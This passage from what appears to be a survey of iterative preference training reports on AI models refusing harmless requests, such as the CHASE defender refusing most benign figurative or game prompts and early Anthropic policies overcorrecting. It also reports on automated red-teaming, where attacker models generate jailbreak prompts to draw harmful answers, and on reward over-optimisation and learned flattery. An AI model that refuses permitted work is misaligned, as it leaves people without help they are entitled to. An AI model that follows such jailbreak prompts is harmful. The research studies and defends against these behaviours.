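| Main test of generalisation | Twelve datasets from other sources | New hypotheses about the same passages |
| Adversarial data on that test | Usually worse than ordinary data | Better than ordinary data |

The two studies disagree mostly because they used different tests. Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on two outside NLI tests, where training on any of the three datasets left accuracy about the same as before the 20 rounds. The advantage they found was limited to the passages in the training data, so it is consistent with the other study, which found no broad improvement.

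The number of rounds probably matters as well. After four rounds, Wallace and colleagues had about 140 adversarial examples per passage, and ordinary data still worked better, so one round with three examples per passage is unlikely to do better. But using so few passages made it possible to collect that many examples on each, and neither study shows what 20 rounds on thousands of passages would do.

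Adversarial data hurt performance on outside tests in the study by Kaushik and colleagues but made no difference in the one by Wallace and colleagues. A likely reason is that Wallace and colleagues started from a model already trained on large, ordinary NLI datasets. In the main comparison by Kaushik and colleagues, the models learned the task only from the new questions, and adding ordinary questions removed much of the harm.

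For preference training, these results suggest that repeatedly targeting a model's failures can improve its performance in a narrow domain if the team collects enough examples there. They give little reason to expect the gains to spread to other domains.

### MART and safety training

In safety training, adversarial prompts are meant to get harmful answers from an assistant. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) began with prompts written by people, then used a second language model, the attacker, to write the rest. The attacker and the target, the model it attacked, both started from LLaMA with 65 billion parameters.

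In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts similar to ones that had worked before. One reward model scored the target's answers for safety and another scored them for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker. The target was trained to imitate its own answers that scored well on both measures.

In most rounds, the target model gave only one answer to each prompt, so it trained mostly on attacks it had already handled well. The training was supervised and used no rejected answers. A preference method could also have used the unsafe answers by pairing each with a safe answer to the same prompt.

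The table shows the percentage of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe:

| Prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts of the same kind | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Outside test | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

More than half of the improvement on the held-out prompts came in the first round. The gains carried over to the outside test, but human ratings showed smaller reductions than the reward model's scores. On the held-out prompts, the share of answers that people judged unsafe fell by 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%, compared with a fall of 85% according to the reward model. The reward model flagged more answers as unsafe than people did before training and fewer afterwards, as one would expect from over-optimisation.

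Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the attacks no longer produced enough training data. On their own helpfulness test, the target model's scores were 3% to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first. An attacker they did not retrain found the fewest failures and improved the target's safety the least, which supports retraining the attacker.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

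More recent systems train the two models at the same time. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, do this with preference pairs:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and writes two new versions of it.
2. The defender, which is the assistant in training, answers each version twice.
3. For each version, a judge compares the defender's two answers. It prefers a safe alternative if the original request was harmful and direct help if it was harmless. The result is a preference pair for the defender.
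4. The judge compares the two versions by how well they misled the defender, which gives a pair for the attacker.
5. Both models train on their pairs with a DPO loss, and the process repeats.

The attacker tries to make the defender help with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. If it were rewarded for any bad answer, it could win by making the defender write nonsense. A version of the request that changes its meaning cannot beat one that preserves it. Paulus and colleagues report that the defender became more helpful and harder to attack.

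Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model for both roles and train it with reinforcement learning. They also prove a result about the endpoint of an idealised version of the game. Suppose the judge gives unsafe answers a negative score and a refusal a score of zero, and that what the defender gains the attacker loses. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If any prompt $x$ gave it a lower score, the attacker would switch to that prompt. Hence, with $\pi_D^*$ as the defender's equilibrium policy,

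$$r(x, \pi_D^*(x)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

This guarantees safety only as the judge measures it, and only if training reaches the equilibrium. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the inequality. Liu and colleagues discourage this by making half of the initial requests harmless and penalising the defender for refusing them.

Their experiments compare the changing attacker with training on a fixed set of attacks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

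| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, DAN | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 74.2% | 16.9% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Changing attacker | 37.2% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

The three attack tests are public collections of adversarial prompts. On WildJailbreak, which also supplied the initial requests for training, fixed attacks accounted for nearly two thirds of the total reduction. They accounted for about half of it on WildGuardTest and all of it on DAN. A changing attacker can help, but a team that has not tried a fixed pool of attacks should do that first. Training for both models also included ordinary conversations, so these results do not show what adversarial prompts would do alone.

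### Attacks absent from training

A defender that succeeds against the attacker used in training may have learned to resist only that attacker. Liu and colleagues therefore tested three automated attack methods that they had not used in training. Averaged over Qwen models of three sizes, the success rates of the two single-message methods fell from 27% to 15% and from 41% to 30%. The third method, which attacks over a whole conversation, still succeeded 69% of the time, down from 84%. These comparisons are with the starting models, so they show that the defence transfers to other attacks but not how much the changing attacker contributed.

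*CoDeL* (2026) defends agents against instructions hidden in the material they read. Attacks that adapted to the defence, and that the defender had never trained on, succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against the best alternative defence. These attacks used the same simulated environment as the training.

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) separates attack methods that contributed to training from those that did not. The average attack success rate was 11.6% with its method, compared with 19.9% with the strongest alternative. That average includes both groups of attacks, so it is less informative about transfer to attack methods that did not contribute to training.

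A defender may also become vulnerable to old attacks again as the attacker switches to new ones. *DACE* (2026) keeps a pool of earlier attacks for this reason and rewards the attacker for variety. Across three models, it improved on an earlier joint-training method in 23 of 27 comparisons on harmful prompts, with little difference on harmless requests. The paper also reports good results against attackers not used in training.

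Over-refusal depends heavily on the method and the model. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, so the share it failed to answer quadrupled. *CHASE* (2026) reports that its defence transferred more widely across attack types than training on fixed templates. But its defender refused more than 70% of harmless prompts in groups involving figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. Attacks often use wording similar to these prompts, as the paper notes, so broad transfer and needless refusals may have the same cause, a rule that depends on how a request sounds.

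### What a changing adversary adds and distorts

An attacker that adapts, like the creator in eva, can look for new failures after a fixed pool of prompts has stopped producing them. Training the defender too can also keep the attacker's prompts varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks relied on a single tactic, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when they trained both.

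The prompts also became less like ordinary text. The starting model's perplexity was 8.6 on attacks developed against the fixed defender and 24.7 on attacks from joint training. Liu and colleagues treat the higher perplexity as evidence of new strategies, but it also makes success on these prompts weaker evidence of how a model handles everyday requests.

Selecting failures distorts the mix of prompts even when the wording is natural. Suppose 10% of users' questions involve arithmetic, and the model fails half of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, it fails 50 arithmetic questions and 45 others, so arithmetic makes up 53% of the failures. Writers who earn a bonus for each failure will push that share higher. If training cuts the error rate on arithmetic to 10% and leaves the rate on other questions unchanged, arithmetic falls to 18% of the failures in the next round. Retraining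 between rounds can therefore correct some of the imbalance, but only if the model improves on the failures that the previous round targeted.

How much the distortion matters depends on who will write the prompts after release. Attackers will look for prompts that make the model fail, so a safety test should include such prompts. Most users are not trying to make it fail, so the team also needs a separate test drawn from ordinary requests, and should keep ordinary prompts in the training data.

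## How production systems run repeated rounds

A company whose chatbot is in use has a steady supply of ordinary requests and can see how people react to the answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated rounds under these conditions in unusual detail. Its models play the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions from Llama 3.1 between early 2024 and spring 2025. V8 to V15 followed the public launch in July 2024, roughly three to six weeks apart.

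### One round of CharacterFlywheel

The aim is engagement, meaning how often and how much people use the characters. A round works as follows:

1. The team samples recent conversations, removes those that fail privacy or safety checks, and prunes near-duplicates. It then adjusts the mix so that, for example, no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations.
2. Annotators see two replies and pick the more engaging one. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some of the bad replies. The team drops pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis.
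3. The comparisons train two reward models. One scores single replies and guides training. The other compares two replies directly and helps with evaluation.
4. For each recent prompt, a model writes several replies. The one with the highest score becomes a target for supervised fine-tuning if it passes a threshold.
5. Starting from Llama 3.1 70B, the team applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on a small set of pairs, then reinforcement learning with newly sampled replies.
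6. After offline tests, about 10% of users get the new version for a week and another 10% keep the old one.

Nie and colleagues give DPO a small role, using it to patch urgent safety and style problems and relying mainly on reinforcement learning for engagement. They start training from Llama 3.1 each time rather than from the previous version. Wolf and colleagues got their best results with similar restarts.

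The team targets the model's failures when it picks prompts for reinforcement learning. Choosing those with the lowest mean reward gave four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, partly because long conversations received low scores whatever the quality of the reply. The team therefore favoured prompts whose replies varied most in score. This agrees with the eva results, but the paper reports no live test of the change.

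The paper does compare prompts of different ages. Two models started from the same weights, and one trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic while the other used prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth of engagement and 1.6% more breadth (both measures are defined below). Both models trained on freshly sampled replies, so the benefit came from the prompts. In this system a prompt includes the conversation so far, so a new model trained on old prompts is continuing conversations that an older model helped to write.

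### Results from live tests

Breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which the average user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. The table gives the change from the previous version with its 95% margin of error. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic |
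|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| V12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 50.3% | 55.7% |

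Six of the eight versions improved both measures, according to Nie and colleagues' own figures, although they write that seven did. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 improved both by more than the margin of error. Some of the gain came from changes other than new training data. V9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, about as much as V9's entire gain.

Depth can also mislead because it leaves out people who stop using the product. Suppose 50 users send 2 messages each and another 50 send 20, for an average of 11. If a new version drives away 25 of the light users, the average among the remaining 75 rises to 14, even though nobody sends more messages. Breadth would fall, so teams need to read the two figures together.

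V12 was the clear setback. The reward model scored its replies far higher than V11's on user traffic but lower on internal traffic, and real users became less active. The researchers concluded that V12 had over-optimised the reward model, and set 65% as the highest safe win rate. They say that later versions stayed within this limit, but V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. The gap in win rate between user and internal traffic seems to be a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version, but this is based on only one failure.

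### Engagement and correctness

The version that keeps people talking longest is not necessarily the most accurate or the best for them. V7 scored 50.5% on MATH, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. On programming tests, the MBPP score fell from 70.0% in V8 to 55.8% in V14, although both versions scored 76.2% on HumanEval.

Instruction following improved from a low start. The score on IFEval, a test with checkable instructions, rose from 59.2% in V2 to 84.8% in V7. The general-purpose Llama model scored 87.5%, so most of the gain brought the characters back towards what a model of that size could already do. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, according to a language model that judged conversations with mildly adversarial testers.

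Users' reactions were a poor target to optimize directly. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learns to reward flattery. The team used these predictions only to help rank replies for supervised fine-tuning. DRIFT, which builds preference pairs from users' complaints, relies on a similar signal.

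Stylistic habits can also enter through the prompts. When the researchers removed all emojis from the replies before scoring them, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The emojis could not have affected the scores, so the policy must have been copying them from earlier turns of the conversation. When prompts come from recent traffic, one version's habits can therefore pass to the next even if they have no effect on the reward.

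The most specific repair was to stop the model replying in English to people who wrote in Hindi. The team built training data from failures in live traffic and added comparisons to correct the reward model's own bias towards English. On a set of hard cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. The general results were less favourable. The share of replies in the right language rose from 62% in V13 to 86% in V15, which left about one in seven in the wrong language.

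### How fast the preference data aged

Nie and colleagues trained four reward models in turn, each on all the comparisons collected up to a certain date, and tested each on all four batches. The first number in each cell is accuracy on static chats, in which annotators judged replies to an existing conversation, and the second is accuracy on interactive chats, in which they held the conversation themselves. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

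| Newest batch in the training data | 23 September 2024 | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

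In less than a month, a reward model lost most of its lead over guessing on static chats and nearly all of it on interactive ones. On static pairs, the share it labelled correctly minus the share it labelled wrongly fell from about 44% to 12%, so a team that labelled new pairs with last month's reward model would get about a quarter of the signal it gave originally.

The September model's accuracy dropped on the first new batch but did not keep falling, and it did no worse on the December batch than on the October one. This looks as if each batch had its own patterns, rather than as if the model were becoming steadily outdated. Changes in the policy, the users, the annotators or their questions could all produce such patterns, and the dates alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. Some of the advantage on familiar batches may also come from similar conversations appearing in both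 the training and test pairs.

The September comparisons were still valid and useful in December, but they were not enough on their own. The December model did slightly better on the September batch than the September model had, so training on newer data did not require forgetting the older preferences. This supports pooling the comparisons from all rounds, which also worked best in the controlled experiment by Wolf and colleagues.

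A team needs reliable test labels to see such changes. In a separate experiment with three annotators per pair, training appeared to raise accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when each test label came from one randomly chosen annotator. On pairs where all three agreed, the same model improved from 66.8% to 71.0%. One label per pair was good enough for training, though, so the extra annotators are best used on the test set.

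### What earlier systems carried forward

Developers were regularly collecting fresh comparisons before DPO. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used its best current policy to collect new comparisons, mixed them with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. To keep the answers varied, the company gave annotators several versions of the policy at once.

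They also tested whether the newer data helped because there was more of it. They trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models, and another with the same number split equally between early models, models that picked the best of several samples, and policies from the later rounds. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy. Because the newer answers were also better, the test supports collecting data from improved models but doesn't show that older data is worse because of its age. Reward-model accuracy was 74% on the early-model data, 70% on the best-of-several data and 67% on the later-round data, because good answers are harder to tell apart.

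At an earlier stage of the project, training against harmful answers overcorrected the policies, which gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. Annotators had been choosing the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

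For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive chat versions. It held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on the best answers sampled from the version before it. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. The researchers noticed the problem by reading the model's output, and a standard set of benchmarks would probably have missed it.

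Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. This fits the evidence for pooling old comparisons and for training DPO on fresh answers. The team also sorted mathematical skills into a taxonomy, identified the weak ones, and asked people for prompts that would teach those skills. In an early version of the supervised stage, training on only short texts badly damaged the model's ability to handle long documents. Making long examples 0.1% of the mix gave the best balance between performance on short and long texts.

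| System | Old comparisons for the reward model | Policy training data | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Kept and mixed with new ones | Prompts from the pooled comparisons, plus generated ones | Usefulness on sensitive topics |
| Llama 2 | Kept | At first the last version's best answers, later those of all versions | Rhyming |
| Llama 3 | Kept | Latest batches for DPO | Long documents, after supervised training on short ones |
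| CharacterFlywheel | Kept | Recent traffic, plus general Llama 3.1 data | Scores on some mathematics and programming tests |

By 2024, other developers also worked in rounds. NVIDIA followed DPO with three rounds of a related method called RPO, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, a commentary on Llama 3.1, lists multiple rounds of training and generation as an assumption of a new default recipe.

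### Recent open models

Open-model developers in 2025 and 2026 apply difficulty filters mostly in reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. Their preference data often has little to do with their own model's failures.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a reasoning model trained on preference pairs whose chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B and whose rejected answers came from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Neither answer came from the model being trained. Imitating the chosen answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. A large, consistent difference in quality can evidently teach a model something even if the rejected answers are not its own mistakes. The experiment did not include pairs built from Olmo's failures, so it does not show whether those would have worked better.

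Before reinforcement learning, the Olmo team sampled eight answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter model and removed prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%. With so few samples, a prompt whose true pass rate is 50% has a 14% chance of being removed. The team also halved the number of prompts from several types of problem that were especially hard for the model. To save time, they started the 32-billion-parameter model with the smaller model's filtered prompts, though they skipped uninformative ones during training. A model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning did about as well with prompts filtered using the DPO model's answers as with prompts filtered using its own.

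NVIDIA comes closer to a targeted round in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The team tested the supervised model on every task, dropped the tasks it always solved, and gradually shifted training from tasks with high pass rates to those with low ones. When progress stalled, the team retested the best current model on all the tasks and built a new sequence. NVIDIA reports that learning was more stable than with random sampling, which favoured easy tasks. The team compared only the whole sequence with random sampling, so the result does not show how much the retesting helped.

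Production systems renew their comparisons of open-ended answers less often. *Nemotron 3 Nano* used existing public preference data and a synthetic safety set, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopted the same collection. The policy still wrote new answers for the judge to score, but the judge had learned human preferences from older answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds newly collected comparisons and puts more weight on a known fault, the mixing of languages. It also has the judge compare every answer with a fixed one from another model, Gemma 4 31B. The fixed answer provides a stable baseline, but comparisons with it may separate good answers less well once the policy beats it nearly every time.

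OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how many rounds of preference data went into their latest closed models, how they chose the prompts, or what they kept between rounds. Nie and colleagues call the methods behind Character.AI and Replika, two rival character chatbots, opaque. Their own CharacterFlywheel paper omits the number of comparisons in each batch and the proportions of the training mix, so another team could follow its procedure but not reproduce it.
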